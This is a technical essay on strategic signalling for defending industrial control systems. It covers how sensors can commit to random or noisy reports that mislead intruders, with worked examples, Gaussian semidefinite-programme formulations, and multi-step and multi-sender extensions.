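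In general, the adversary takes the action the defender likes least only when it is certain that this action is its best, which is why "exposed" is always true. When it takes any other action, it is usually indifferent between two actions. If "protected" left the adversary with a 45% belief that the plant was exposed, the defender could safely report "protected" on a few more exposed days. In the plant, this makes the reports worthless to the adversary, which earns 20 whether it uses or ignores them.

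Committing to a rule in advance can lead the operator to reveal more. In the tank, the operator's best committed rule is to report the exact level. The adversary drains its posterior estimate, which is right on average under any rule, so no rule can make it leave 10 centimetres on average. The operator's expected loss is the adversary's average squared error plus 10². Exact reports reduce that error to zero, so the loss is 100, compared with 408 with the two intervals. Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2017), in *Dynamic Signaling Games with Quadratic Criteria under Nash and Stackelberg Equilibria*, prove the same contrast for games that last many rounds. With squared costs and a fixed, known disagreement, the committed sender reveals everything, while in the last round of the Nash game the sender reports only intervals.

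A committed defender's best signalling rule depends on how its preferred outcome varies with the state. Suppose that for each extra centimetre of water the adversary wants to drain 1 centimetre more and the operator wants to drain α centimetres more. Kamenica and Gentzkow solve a problem of this form and find that full disclosure is best if α is above one half and silence is best if it is below. If the two sides agree about the average, the operator's loss is (1 − α)² × 833 with exact reports and α² × 833 with none. These losses are 33 and 533 at α = 0.8, and 300 and 133 at α = 0.4. A fixed gap between the two sides, like the 10 centimetres, adds the same amount to both losses, so it does not affect the choice. When the state includes several quantities, the defender can reveal some combinations of them and hide others, which is the basis of the Gaussian models.

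### The case for assuming that the adversary knows

Adversaries eventually learn any widely used defence, so Sayin and Başar want a rule that, unlike a secret one, still works once adversaries know it. The 2019 paper on robust sensors mentions an earlier scheme that encodes sensor outputs to make false data easier to detect, and notes that this scheme becomes useless as soon as an adversary obtains the code.

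Committing to a rule also cannot leave the defender worse off than in a Nash equilibrium, provided the adversary settles ties in the defender's favour, because the defender can always commit to the rule it would have used there. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating gives the sender a better result. In the plant, 20 successful attacks in 100 days is therefore the best possible result against any adversary that reasons correctly, whatever the defender can promise.

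But the argument that adversaries will learn a deployed defence establishes less than it seems to. In most of computer security, assuming that the adversary knows the design is pessimistic, but here it favours the defender. An adversary who has never heard of the two-thirds rule may ignore the reports and attack every day, in which case 60 attacks succeed instead of 20. The defender needs the adversary both to know the rule and to believe that the defender will keep to it, and either condition can fail.

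#### Can the defender keep its promise?

Whenever the rule requires the report "exposed", the defender would rather send "protected". An operator who typed the report each morning would face that temptation on 20 days out of 100. Building the rule into a sensor, including the random draws, removes the temptation. This resembles one of the cases in which Kamenica and Gentzkow consider commitment realistic, where the sender cannot avoid learning the facts but can commit to a procedure for disclosing them. Their examples are a school with a coarse grading policy and an agency that decides in advance how it will score hospitals.

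The promise can be somewhat weaker. They prove that the outcomes are the same if the sender can hold back a result but cannot forge one. Suppose a tamper-proof device in the plant issues a signed report that the operator may block. The operator would block every "exposed" report, and the adversary would learn to interpret silence as "exposed", so the 20 attacks would happen as before. The defence fails if the operator can make the device sign "protected" at will, so a sensor whose software the operator can rewrite remotely offers a weaker guarantee than one with the rule in its hardware.

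If nothing physical holds the defender to its announced rule, concern for its reputation may. Suppose it secretly reports "protected" every day. While the adversary trusts the report, successful attacks fall from 20 per 100 days to none. Once the adversary catches on, they rise to 60. Compared with following the rule, cheating prevents 0.2 attacks a day before discovery and adds 0.4 a day afterwards, so it reduces the total only if the deception lasts more than twice as long as the rest of the contest.

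The adversary could discover the deception quickly. If it learns after each report whether the plant was exposed, there is an 85% chance that after 25 reports of "protected" it has counted more exposed days than protected ones. Reputation is therefore a reasonable safeguard against intruders who stay for years, like those in the Dragonfly case, but a poor one against an intruder who plans a single strike.

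#### Can the adversary learn the rule?

An adversary usually isn't told the signalling rule and has to infer it from what it sees. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver in this position, facing a sender that commits to one rule throughout. In each round, the receiver sees a signal, acts on its current estimate of what that signal means, and then observes the true state. For each signal, it estimates the probability of each state as the proportion of times that state has followed the signal so far.

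The rules that are best against a fully informed receiver do badly here because they leave it indifferent between attacking and not attacking. After "protected", the plant is exposed exactly half the time. An adversary who has counted 25 such days has a one-half chance of having seen the plant exposed on most of them, in which case they will attack after "protected" too. On average, successful attacks rise from 20 to 40 per 100 days. Longer observation hardly changes this, because the observed proportion of exposed days stays about as likely to fall just above a half as just below it.

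The defender can make the signal's meaning clearer by deceiving less. If it hides only half of the exposed days, the adversary is no longer indifferent about whether to attack. A fully informed adversary then succeeds on 30 days instead of 20. But an adversary that has counted 25 "protected" days succeeds on about 37, and one that has counted 100 succeeds on about 32. Against both of these adversaries, the defender does better than it would with the more deceptive rule.

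Probine and colleagues prove a general bound on what the sender loses when the receiver has to learn the rule. If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the loss after k rounds is at most

Σ √(p(s) / k) × ν(s) / d(s),

where the sum runs over the signals, p(s) is how often signal s appears, ν(s) measures how uncertain the state remains after it, and d(s) is the distance from the receiver's belief to the nearest belief at which it would change its action. For the two-thirds rule d is zero after "protected", so the bound guarantees nothing. For the half rule it guarantees a loss of no more than 0.58 after 100 rounds. The actual loss is only about 0.03, so the formula is a better guide to what makes a rule learnable than to how much the defender will lose.

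The formula is a reason to use few signals, since the receiver needs time to learn each one. Probine and colleagues also construct a family of problems in which learning is especially slow. With n states, the receiver must see a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as n⁴ before the sender can come within 1/n of its best payoff. In a comparable contest without signals, where the follower learns only how often the leader takes each action, a number growing like n³ log n is enough.

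They then used two computational methods to search for learnable rules. The first adjusts the rule step by step to raise the sender's simulated payoff after a chosen number of rounds. The second designs the rule for a receiver who sometimes makes mistakes, particularly when two actions are almost equally good, so it favours rules that give the receiver a clearer preference between actions. In a test problem with four states, the first method did best up to about 300 rounds and the second did well after that. The standard rule did poorly however long the receiver watched.

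In a larger example, a city planner sends safety alerts to visitors who want to be near the centre but away from an incident. The map has 40 locations and 20 possible incidents. The rule designed for 100 rounds of learning gets its value from two signals, compared with four for the standard rule, and makes the visitors' best choice stand out more.

Generalizing from these visitors to an intruder is a large step. Visitors learn each day where the incident was, but an intruder who stays away on a "protected" day may never find out whether the plant was exposed. The intruder may therefore learn much more slowly than in the model, or only from failed attacks. Human attackers may also depart from the calculated reply for reasons the model leaves out. Hiding slightly fewer exposed days than the formula allows is a precaution that gives up little protection. With 39 instead of 40, the adversary's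 belief after "protected" is 49.4%, and a fully informed adversary succeeds on 21 days.

### When the two sides want opposite things

The two-thirds rule works because the adversary dislikes failed attacks and the defender is indifferent to them. The reports spare the adversary 40 failed attacks, and that benefit makes up for the 40 exposed days on which the reports also keep it away.

Suppose instead that the defender gains 1 from each failed attack, perhaps because it captures the intruder's tools. Each side's gain is now the other's loss. With no reports, the defender suffers 60 successful attacks and gains from 40 failed ones, a net loss of 20. Under the two-thirds rule, it suffers 20 successful attacks and gains nothing, so its net loss is still 20 and the reports no longer help. Under full disclosure, it loses 60.

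When the two sides' interests are wholly opposed, the defender can do no better than reveal nothing. The adversary can always ignore the signals and act on its prior belief, so signals can never lower its expected gain, which is also the defender's expected loss.

Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026) prove this geometrically in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*. Whatever the adversary believes, its best action is the worst one for the defender, so the defender's payoff at each belief is the lowest of several straight lines, one for each action. These lowest values form a curve that bends downwards (a concave function), so the average of the payoffs at two beliefs is never higher than the payoff at their average. A signal that splits the adversary's belief in two therefore cannot help the defender.

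Between these cases the benefit shrinks gradually. If a failed attack is worth v to the defender, the two-thirds rule saves the defender 40 × (1 − v) over 100 days compared with silence. The saving is 20 at v = 0.5, and the rule does harm when v is above 1. A defender who wants to catch intruders should therefore be less willing to warn them off.

### Revealing, hiding and misinforming

Kazıklı and colleagues work out when a committed sender should use each of three kinds of rule. A rule reveals if it gives every state its own message. It hides truthfully if it always sends the same message for several states, as the tank operator's rule does with its two intervals. It misinforms if it randomises between messages for one state and also uses one of those messages for a different state, as the two-thirds rule does.

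In the main model, the receiver tries to name the true state and earns 1 if it is right. The adversary at the plant has the same problem, since attacking amounts to guessing "exposed" and staying away amounts to guessing "protected". When there are two states and one is more likely than the other, the best signalling rule depends on when the sender wants the receiver to be wrong.

| What the sender wants | Best rule |
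|---|---|
| The receiver to be right in both states | Reveal |
| The receiver to be wrong in the less likely state, at least as strongly as in the likelier one | Hide everything |
| The receiver to be wrong in the likelier state, and in the less likely one either right or wrong with a weaker preference | Misinform |

The plant is more likely to be exposed than protected, and when it is exposed, the defender always wants the adversary to be wrong about its state. If failed attacks harm the defender, for example by causing false alarms, it wants the adversary to be right on protected days and should misinform. It should also misinform if it gains from failed attacks but loses more from successful ones. If it gains at least as much from failed attacks as it loses from successful ones, it should hide everything. If both states were equally likely, the adversary would already be indifferent, and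 the defender would have no use for random reports.

With more states, Kazıklı and colleagues first find the best rule without randomness and then ask whether randomness improves on it.

- Revealing everything is the best rule without randomness if the sender never wants the receiver to name a likelier state in place of the true one. Only likelier states matter, because a receiver who hears one message for two states names the likelier of them. Randomness then helps only if it helps for some pair of states. If the sender always prefers the receiver to be right, it never does.
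- Hiding everything is the best rule without randomness if the sender gains nothing by separating any state, or any pair of states, from the rest. Randomness then helps if there is some belief that leaves the receiver torn between guesses and that suits the sender better than the receiver's usual guess would.
- Dividing the states into groups can also be the best rule without randomness. The sender then has to check for useful mixtures within each group and across groups.

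There are only finitely many beliefs to check, namely those in which the receiver is certain of one state or considers several states equally likely and rules out the others. With three states, there are seven such beliefs. If the sender's payoff never jumps as the receiver's belief changes, the best rule is either to reveal everything or to reveal nothing, so no search is needed.

An example with three pumping stations shows what misinforming can add. On any given day, one station has a weak point: A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. The adversary can attack one station and only wants to hit the weak one. The defender loses 10 if an attack succeeds at A, which supplies a hospital, and 1 if it succeeds at B or C.

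| Rule | Adversary's chance of success | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the weak station | 100% | 5.5 |
| Reveal nothing, so that the adversary attacks A | 50% | 5 |
| Name B or C truthfully; when A is weak, name B 60% of the time and C 40% | 50% | 0.5 |

In this example, no deterministic rule is better for the defender than sending no reports. Under the random rule, a report of "B" means that the weak point is equally likely to be at A or B, and a report of "C" means that it is equally likely to be at A or C. The adversary succeeds as often as it would with no reports, so it has no reason to object, but its successes now happen where they do the least damage. Deception-as-defence relies on this overlap between the defender's and the adversary's aims.

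The adversary is again indifferent between A and B, however, and chooses B only because of the convention about ties. If it picked A half the time, the average loss would be 2.75. The defender can reduce this risk by truthfully reporting that A is weak on a tenth of the days when it is. After any other report, the adversary thinks the named station is more likely to be weak than A, by 53% to 47%. The defender's average loss under this rule is 1.

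## Choosing the best signal for a Gaussian state

The plant and the pumping stations have two or three possible states, so their defenders can check every belief worth inducing. But the state of a real process is usually a list of numbers that can take any value, and a signalling rule can be any random function of that list, so a defender can't search through every rule. In their 2019 framework, Sayin and Başar show that the defender only needs to choose one matrix if both sides have quadratic costs and the state is Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of its numbers follows a bell curve.

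### From all possible rules to one matrix

Let x be the state, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and let u be the adversary's command. The expected costs are

adversary: E‖Q_A x − R_A u‖²

defender: E‖Q_D x − R_D u‖²

where E is the average and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a list. The matrices Q and R describe what each party wants the command to match. In the earlier example of the tank with a weak pipe, x consists of the correction a and the extra water b. The adversary wants the command a + b, so Q_A is the row [1 1]. The operator wants a, so Q_D is the row [1 0]. R_A and R_D are both 1.

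The adversary knows the rule and has seen the signal s when it chooses its command. With a squared cost, it needs only the posterior estimate x̂ = E[x | s], and its best reply is

u = (R_A′R_A)⁻¹ R_A′Q_A x̂.

The prime marks a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. This is the ordinary least-squares formula, and it works as long as every part of the command affects the adversary's cost. In the tank, it reduces to u = â + b̂. The command is linear in the estimate, so doubling the estimate doubles the command.

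The defender can predict this reply and put it into its own cost, which becomes E‖Q_D x − M x̂‖² with M = R_D(R_A′R_A)⁻¹R_A′Q_A. Multiplying out the square gives three terms. The first contains only x, so the signal cannot change it. The second contains only x̂. The third multiplies x by x̂, but the average of x over all the occasions that produce the same signal is x̂ itself, so x̂ can replace x there. The result is

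defender's cost = Tr(HV) + c

with V = M′M − M′Q_D − Q_D′M and c = Tr(Q_D′Q_D Σ).

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H, the estimate covariance, is the covariance matrix of x̂. For a state with two quantities, Tr(HV) is H₁₁V₁₁ + 2H₁₂V₁₂ + H₂₂V₂₂. V depends only on the two sides' objectives. The signalling rule affects the cost only through H, so two rules with the same H give the defender the same cost.

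In the tank example, V has −1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and c is 100. The operator's cost is therefore 100 − H₁₁ + H₂₂. This formula gives the same costs as before for silence, full disclosure and a signal that reveals only a.

Some matrices H are impossible. The adversary's remaining error, x − x̂, has covariance Σ − H, and no variance can be negative. For symmetric matrices, Σ ≥ H means that every weighted sum of the quantities has at least as large a variance under Σ as under H. Every signalling rule therefore satisfies

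Σ ≥ H ≥ 0.

H = 0 corresponds to silence and H = Σ to full disclosure. These bounds hold for any distribution of the state.

For a Gaussian state, the converse also holds. Any H between the bounds comes from some rule of the form s = L′x + n, a linear function of the state plus independent Gaussian noise. To apply such a rule, the sensor rescales and rotates the state into independent quantities with variance 1, using a rotation that also makes H diagonal. The diagonal entries of H then lie between 0 and 1. For a quantity whose entry is λ, the sensor sends that quantity plus noise of variance (1 − λ)/λ. It adds no noise if λ is 1, and sends nothing about the quantity if λ is 0. The earlier sensor, which reads a level of variance 100 with an error variance of 25, is the case λ = 0.8.

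The defender now minimises Tr(SV) over symmetric matrices S with Σ ≥ S ≥ 0. This is a semidefinite programme, a type of matrix optimisation that standard software can solve. For a state with ten quantities, it has 55 unknowns. The construction above turns the best S into a signalling rule, and no other rule, linear or not, does better.

Because a linear rule can reach every H, the defender can add requirements on H and still use a linear rule. For example, it might require that an honest reader of the same signal can estimate some quantity to a given accuracy. *Learning How to Strategically Disclose Information* (2024) adds a penalty for signalling based on how much the signal reduces the receiver's uncertainty, and finds that linear rules with noise still suffice.

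### Revealing the aligned part and hiding the rest

For a single signal, the defender can solve the programme by hand. Rescale V by the state's own spread to get W = Σ^½ V Σ^½, where Σ^½ is the matrix whose square is Σ. The eigenvectors of W are the directions in which it only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalues are the factors by which it does so. Each eigenvector here corresponds to one weighted sum of the state's quantities, and these sums contribute separately to the defender's cost:

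cost = c + λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + …

T₁ is the fraction of the first sum's variance that the signal reveals, and λ₁ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The defender should set T to 1 where λ is negative and to 0 where it is positive. Sayin and Başar call the terms with negative eigenvalues the aligned part of the objectives and the others the misaligned part. The lowest possible cost is c plus the sum of the negative eigenvalues, and the best rule needs no noise.

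The economist Wataru Tamura had already solved this single-stage problem in a 2014 working paper, *A Theory of Multidimensional Information Disclosure*. He used a semidefinite programme to find a lower bound on the sender's cost and showed that linear rules reach it when the state is Gaussian.

If all the eigenvalues of V have the same sign, the best signal reveals either the whole state or nothing. In the example that opens *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022), the state has independent standard Gaussian components and the sender wants the receiver to estimate kx instead of x. V is then 1 − 2k times the identity, so Kamenica and Gentzkow's threshold of one half for a single quantity also holds for a state with many components. If the signs are mixed, the defender reveals some combinations of the components and hides others.

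In the tank, the aligned part is simply a. Usually it is a mixture. Suppose the adversary stops caring about the alarm and wants only the extra water that strains the pipe. Call that quantity z, call the operator's correction t, and let them be independent with variance 1. The adversary sets the valve to its estimate of z, and the operator wants the valve to match t. Sayin and Başar use this set-up as their illustration, with a defender who wants the adversary to perceive z as t. Here

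V = [[1, −1], [−1, 0]] and c = 1.

The two sides seem to have nothing in common, since z carries no information about t. But the eigenvalues of V are 1.618 and −0.618, so there is an aligned part. The eigenvector for −0.618 gives the best signal,

s = 0.526 z + 0.851 t,

and the operator's cost is 1 − 0.618 = 0.382.

| Signal | Adversary's estimate of z | Operator's cost | Adversary's error |
|---|---|---|---|
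| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| t alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z and t in full | z | 2 | 0 |
| z + t | 0.5z + 0.5t | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.526z + 0.851t | 0.276z + 0.447t | 0.382 | 0.724 |

The adversary multiplies the best signal by 0.526 to estimate z, and the resulting command depends more on t than on z. The adversary knows this but still follows the signal, because doing so reduces its mean squared error from 1 to 0.724 and it cannot separate z from t in a single number. The operator includes just enough of z to make the signal worth following, since the adversary would ignore a signal that contained only t.

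The signal can still mislead the adversary on individual days. If z is 1 and t is −1, the signal is −0.325 and the adversary estimates z at −0.17, which has the wrong sign. In about two cases in five, the estimate is further from the true z than the adversary's initial guess of zero.

The method is limited when t varies much more than z, because the adversary's estimate of z cannot vary more than z does. With the variances from the earlier tank example, 25 for the pipe and 100 for the operator's correction, the best signal lowers the operator's cost only from 100 to 61.

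An accuracy requirement raises the operator's cost only slightly here. Suppose someone else reads the signal and needs to know t with an error variance of at most 0.2. The best signal without this requirement gives an error variance of 0.276. The best rule that meets the requirement sends z + 2t, which raises the operator's cost from 0.382 to 0.4.

The defender still has to commit to the rule. If the adversary always multiplied the signal by 0.526, a defender who could abandon the rule would send t/0.526 and make the valve match t exactly.

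The best signal also depends on whether the gap between the two sides' objectives is private and random. Suppose the defender wants the adversary's estimate to equal z + θ, where θ is that gap. If θ is a fixed number that both sides know, a committed defender reveals everything, as with the tank that the operator had to drain. Sarıtaş and colleagues stress that this result does not carry over to a private, random gap. If θ is private and independent of z, and both have variance 1, the best signal is 0.851z + 0.526θ. The defender's mean squared error is then 0.382, compared with 1 for full disclosure and 2 for silence.

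### When the state is not Gaussian

Two Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so a sensor can reveal one and leave the adversary's estimate of the other unchanged. This can fail for other distributions. Sayin and Başar consider two uncorrelated quantities, each with variance 1, and an H that fully reveals the first and reveals nothing about the second. This H lies within the bounds, but there may be no rule that produces it.

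Suppose the correction a that the operator wants is −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability. Let b be 5 when a is −10 or 10, and −10 when a is 0. The covariance of a and b is zero, but a determines b. As in the first version of the tank, the adversary wants a + b. If the state were Gaussian with the same variances and covariance, revealing a alone would reduce the operator's cost to zero. Here, revealing a also reveals b, so the cost is 50.

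The operator can do better by being vague. It reports "not high" whenever a is −10 and "not low" whenever a is 10, and picks one of the two reports at random when a is 0. After either report, the adversary's estimate of b is zero. The operator's cost is 22, compared with 67 for silence, and no other rule gives a lower cost.

Sayin and Başar's condition for failure, that the quantities are uncorrelated but dependent, is slightly too broad, because the average of b must also change with a. If a affected only the size of b, and a coin toss decided the sign of b, the signal could reveal a and leave the estimate of b at zero.

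The semidefinite programme still gives a lower bound on the defender's cost for any distribution, because the bounds on H always hold. A Gaussian state is therefore the best case for the defender for a given covariance matrix. An engineer who applies the Gaussian formula to a process with sharp limits or on–off behaviour should expect less protection than the formula predicts.

### Signals over many steps

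An adversary who stays in the system receives a signal at every step and remembers the earlier ones. Consider a state that changes by x(k+1) = A x(k) + w(k) and that the adversary's commands do not affect. (Valves that change the state need a further argument, which belongs with the closed-loop designs.) Before the second signal arrives, the adversary already has the estimate A x̂(1), which has covariance A H(1) A′. A new signal can add to this knowledge but cannot remove any of it. The bounds therefore become

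Σ(k) ≥ H(k) ≥ A H(k−1) A′

with H(0) = 0.

Sayin and Başar prove that for a Gaussian state, every sequence of matrices within these bounds can be produced by memoryless linear rules with noise, where the signal at step k depends only on the current state x(k) and the noise. The defender's total cost is the sum of Tr(H(k)V(k)) plus a constant, and the problem is again a semidefinite programme, with one matrix for each step.

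What the defender reveals now limits what it can hide later. *Hierarchical Multi-stage Gaussian Signaling Games* (Sayin, Akyol and Başar, 2016) shows that the defender therefore cannot treat each step as a separate problem. When a sensor and a controller want the same thing, the sensor can send only what is new since the last step. When their aims differ, such a rule is generally not good enough. In the paper's numerical examples, the defender wants the estimate to match z + θ over up to ten steps. The best signal at each step is a single number, z plus a multiple of θ, and the weight on θ grows over time if θ is more persistent than z.

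A two-step version of the z and t example shows what goes wrong when the defender thinks only of the present. Let both quantities keep a variance of 1, with

z(2) = 0.7 z(1) + noise and t(2) = −0.7 t(1) + noise.

The operator's correction t tends to overshoot, so a high value is usually followed by a low one. An adversary who remembers a high first signal will expect z to stay high when t is likely to be low. The first signal therefore pushes the adversary's second command in the wrong direction for the operator. The table gives the operator's cost for each first signal, assuming the operator then chooses the best available second signal.

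| First signal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.526z + 0.851t (best for step 1 alone) | 0.382 | 1.042 | 1.424 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.382 | 1.382 |
| 0.375z + 0.927t | 0.445 | 0.932 | 1.377 |
| 0.375z + 0.927t + noise of variance 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.702 | 1.369 |

If the operator sends the signal that is best for the first step, it does worse at the second step than if it had stayed silent at both. Even sending no signal at the first step gives it a lower total loss over the two steps.

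### Does the best rule ever need noise?

The last row of the table contradicts a published theorem. Sayin and colleagues state in the multi-stage paper that memoryless linear rules without noise are always optimal for this kind of problem, and Sayin and Başar repeat the result in the 2019 framework. But in this example, the lowest total any noise-free linear rule can reach is 1.377, and the rule with noise has a total of 1.369.

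In an earlier conference paper, *On the Structure of Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Gaussian Signaling Games*, Sayin, Akyol and Başar (2016) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied a defender who wants the adversary's estimate to match a state plus a private bias, both single numbers. They concluded that a noise-free linear rule is optimal only if the state and the bias are equally persistent, so in most cases the defender should add noise. They explain this as a trade-off, because the signal that is best now gives away too much about the next step.

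The two papers' different assumptions cannot explain their disagreement. The conference paper allows only linear rules, with or without noise, while the multi-stage paper allows any rule and a state with many quantities. But for a Gaussian state, linear rules with noise already achieve every possible H, so allowing other rules does not lower the cost. The conference paper's problem is also a special case of the multi-stage paper's, except for processes with no persistence, which the multi-stage paper excludes.

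Both claims are too strong, and each proof has a gap. The multi-stage proof correctly starts from the fact that a linear cost over a convex set is lowest at an extreme point, one that is not a mixture of other points in the set. It then looks for the extreme points by varying H(1) while holding H(2) fixed, but it uses a formula in which H(2) changes with H(1). This removes a constraint that can matter. The conference proof assumes that a noise-free first signal can be best only if it does no harm at the second step, but the gain at the first step could be larger than the harm.

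The two-step example also shows the second error if the defender's objective is replaced with the one in the conference paper. Let z be the state, and let the bias θ follow the same equation as t. The two are not equally persistent, since one coefficient is 0.7 and the other is −0.7. The best noise-free rule has a total cost of 1.02, and adding any noise to the first signal raises that cost.

Noise can help because the lowest cost from the second step onwards is a convex function of H(1), so the best compromise between the two steps may be to reveal a combination only partly. With a single step, the cost is linear in each direction, and the best choice is always to reveal a combination fully or hide it.

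The defender still never needs anything more complicated than a memoryless linear rule with noise. The semidefinite programme is still correct, and its solution shows whether a particular problem requires noise. In the example, noise improves the result by only about half a per cent, so an engineer who prefers a simple sensor would lose little by leaving it out.

### When the defender's own readings are noisy

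So far the defender has known the state exactly. With real sensors it has only the noisy measurements y(k) = C x(k) + v(k), so its signal cannot reveal more about the state than those measurements do. For one signal, the upper bound on H is therefore the covariance of the defender's own estimate instead of Σ.

Suppose the operator in the z and t example knows t but measures z with an error of variance 1, equal to the variance of z. Its best estimate of z is half the reading, and this estimate has a variance of 0.5. The rescaled matrix W then has eigenvalues 1 and −0.5, so the operator's cost is 0.5 instead of 0.382. The best signal is the sum of t and the estimate of z, and the adversary's error rises from 0.724 to 0.833. A poor sensor hurts both sides because the operator has less genuine information to make the signal worth following.

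With many steps, old measurements still help to estimate the current state, so the sensor's best signal may depend on all of them. Sayin and Başar handle this by treating the full record of measurements as a longer state. Let Y(k) be the covariance of the adversary's estimate of that record. Then H(k) = D(k) Y(k) D(k)′ for a matrix D(k) that the defender can compute in advance, and the problem is a semidefinite programme in Y. The matrices grow with every step, and for a state of ten quantities, Y has 100 rows after ten steps.

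The signal needs only as many numbers as the state, because the sensor can compute the estimate that an adversary would form from the longer signals and send that instead. This requires memory in the sensor, which an intruder might find. The argument for noisy measurements over many steps also covers only linear rules with noise, so another kind of rule might do better.

All these results assume that the signal arrives exactly as the sensor sent it. Sarıtaş and colleagues consider a channel that adds noise. The best committed rule is then still linear if the state is a single number and the channel carries a single number, but it may be nonlinear when they involve several numbers.

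### Several senders

An adversary in a shared controller may read signals from more than one defender, such as a water company and the utility downstream of it. *Value of Information in Games with Multiple Strategic Information Providers* (Velicheti, Bastopcu and Başar, 2023) studies several senders who know the same Gaussian state but have different quadratic costs. The senders commit to their signalling rules at the same time, each choosing its best rule given the others', and the receiver then responds to all the signals together.

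No sender can hide what another reveals. If the other senders' signals alone produce the estimate covariance G, a sender can only change it to a matrix H with Σ ≥ H ≥ G. An outcome is therefore an equilibrium when no sender wants to add information to it. Full disclosure is always an equilibrium, because nothing remains to add, but there are usually others. Velicheti and colleagues look for equilibria that reveal as little as possible and show that linear rules without noise can reach one.

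Suppose the water company wants the valve to match t, as before, and the downstream utility wants it to match −t, because it needs less water when the tank needs more. The adversary still wants the valve to match z. If the company sends its best signal, 0.526z + 0.851t, the utility gains by revealing the remaining information, so the adversary learns both z and t. The mean squared difference between the valve setting and t then rises from 0.382 to 2.

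Both senders do better in the equilibrium where each sends only t. The adversary then learns nothing about z and leaves the valve alone, so each sender has a cost of 1. Adding information about z would only raise a sender's own cost, and neither sender can hide t from the adversary while the other sends it.

Velicheti and colleagues conclude that the receiver benefits when senders compete rather than cooperate. In the example, two cooperating senders would also keep z hidden, so the adversary does at least as well when they compete. But the adversary may do better or worse than it did against the company alone, when its error was 0.724. With two competing senders, its error is anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the equilibrium. A second defender with opposite interests can therefore deprive the adversary of the information that the first had used as bait, or can force both defenders to reveal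 everything.

They extend the analysis to many steps and to several receivers with linked objectives. Choosing a stable outcome for each step in turn gives an equilibrium of the whole game. This would be a poor plan for a single defender, as the two-step table shows. With several senders it can be stable, because a sender who would prefer the group to reveal less cannot bring that about alone.

Competition also has a weaker effect when disclosure is expensive. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) analyses a different model, in which each sender holds evidence and either discloses or conceals it. If disclosure has a cost, a sender who expects another to disclose has more reason to conceal, because the other's evidence is likely to move the receiver's belief in the right direction anyway. For example, two utilities that would each have to install an extra sensor to correct the other's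 signals might both decide not to.

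## Sensors that serve the operator and mislead an intruder

In most of the examples so far, only the adversary read the signal. In a working plant the honest controller depends on the same signal, so the defender needs one signalling rule that works whoever is in control.

The z and t example shows the trade-off. The operator wants the valve to match t, and an intruder wants it to match z. Suppose an intruder is in control 30% of the time. The rest of the time, an honest controller reads the same signal and sets the valve to its best estimate of t. The operator's loss is the mean squared gap between the valve setting and t.

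| Signal | Cost with the honest controller | Cost with an intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| z and t in full | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t alone | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.526z + 0.851t (best against a certain intruder) | 0.276 | 0.382 | 0.308 |
| 0.267z + 0.964t | 0.071 | 0.557 | 0.217 |

The honest controller doesn't need z, so sending t alone serves it perfectly and halves the damage from an intrusion. The signal in the last row goes further by including a little of z as bait for the intruder, which makes the honest controller's estimate of t slightly worse.

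The defender can find this best blend by averaging the two matrices V with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and solving the same semidefinite programme as before. This works because the operator's cost is linear in the estimate covariance H, whoever reads the signal.

When intrusions are rare, nearly all the protection comes from withholding information the honest controller does not need, which does not harm its performance. At an intrusion probability of 1%, the average loss is 0.02 under full disclosure, 0.01 with t alone and 0.0099 with the best blend.

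### How feedback complicates the game

In a control loop, an adversary's commands change the state that the sensor then measures, so the adversary can use a command to gain information.

An adversary may accept a poor command now in order to learn more from the next signal. For example, a tank's level might be either 4 or 8 centimetres above normal, with equal probability, and its sensor might report only whether the level is more than 10 centimetres above normal. If the adversary does nothing, the report is "below" in both cases. If it adds 4 centimetres, the level becomes 8 or 12, and the next report shows which. The adversary's best command then depends on more than its current estimate, and a defender choosing a signalling rule would have to predict all such experiments.

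If a linear sensor reports the level plus random noise, adding 4 centimetres raises both possible readings by 4 centimetres and leaves them as far apart as before. The adversary knows what it added and can subtract it, so no command makes the next reading more informative.

Sayin and Başar turn this observation into a method. They define a control-free state x°, the state the process would have had if nobody had sent any commands:

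x°(k+1) = A x°(k) + w(k), with x°(1) = x(1).

The real state is x° plus the accumulated effect of past commands, B u(k−1) + A B u(k−2) + …. A linear signal is therefore a signal about x° plus a term that whoever sent the commands can calculate and subtract. The estimate of x° is the same whether an honest controller or an intruder sends the commands, so a single sequence of matrices H describes what the signals reveal in both cases.

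The costs need a similar change. The operator's cost in a control loop adds up squared deviations and squared commands. By completing the square, control theorists rewrite this sum as a constant plus a weighted sum of

(u(k) + K(k) x(k))².

The constant is the cost of the disturbances, which no sensor can prevent. K(k) is the share of the deviation that the best command removes. For the tank, with equal weights on deviations and commands, K is 0.5 at the last step, 0.6 at the step before, and close to 0.618 earlier on. A further substitution replaces the state with x° and adjusts each command for the ones before it. Each party's best adjusted command is then −K times its estimate of x°, with its own K. The operator's cost is a constant plus the sum of Tr(H(k)V(k)), as it was without feedback.

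The method depends on the intruder knowing the past commands, because otherwise it cannot subtract their effect. In their 2018 paper, Sayin and Başar assume that each intruder takes over from the honest controller, whose commands it can reconstruct from the earlier signals. An intruder that takes over from another intruder subtracts the wrong amount, and Sayin and Başar leave that case for later work.

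The defender must also use linear rules, with or without noise. In *Secure Sensor Design for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, Sayin and Başar (2017) treated the sensor's outputs as if they did not depend on the controller's commands, and concluded that memoryless linear outputs can be optimal among all rules. In later papers, they claim only that their rule for control loops is the best linear one. With a nonlinear sensor, the best command may have no formula and may not be unique. Whether a nonlinear sensor could protect a loop better than a linear one is an open question.

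### A simulated plant with two possible intruders

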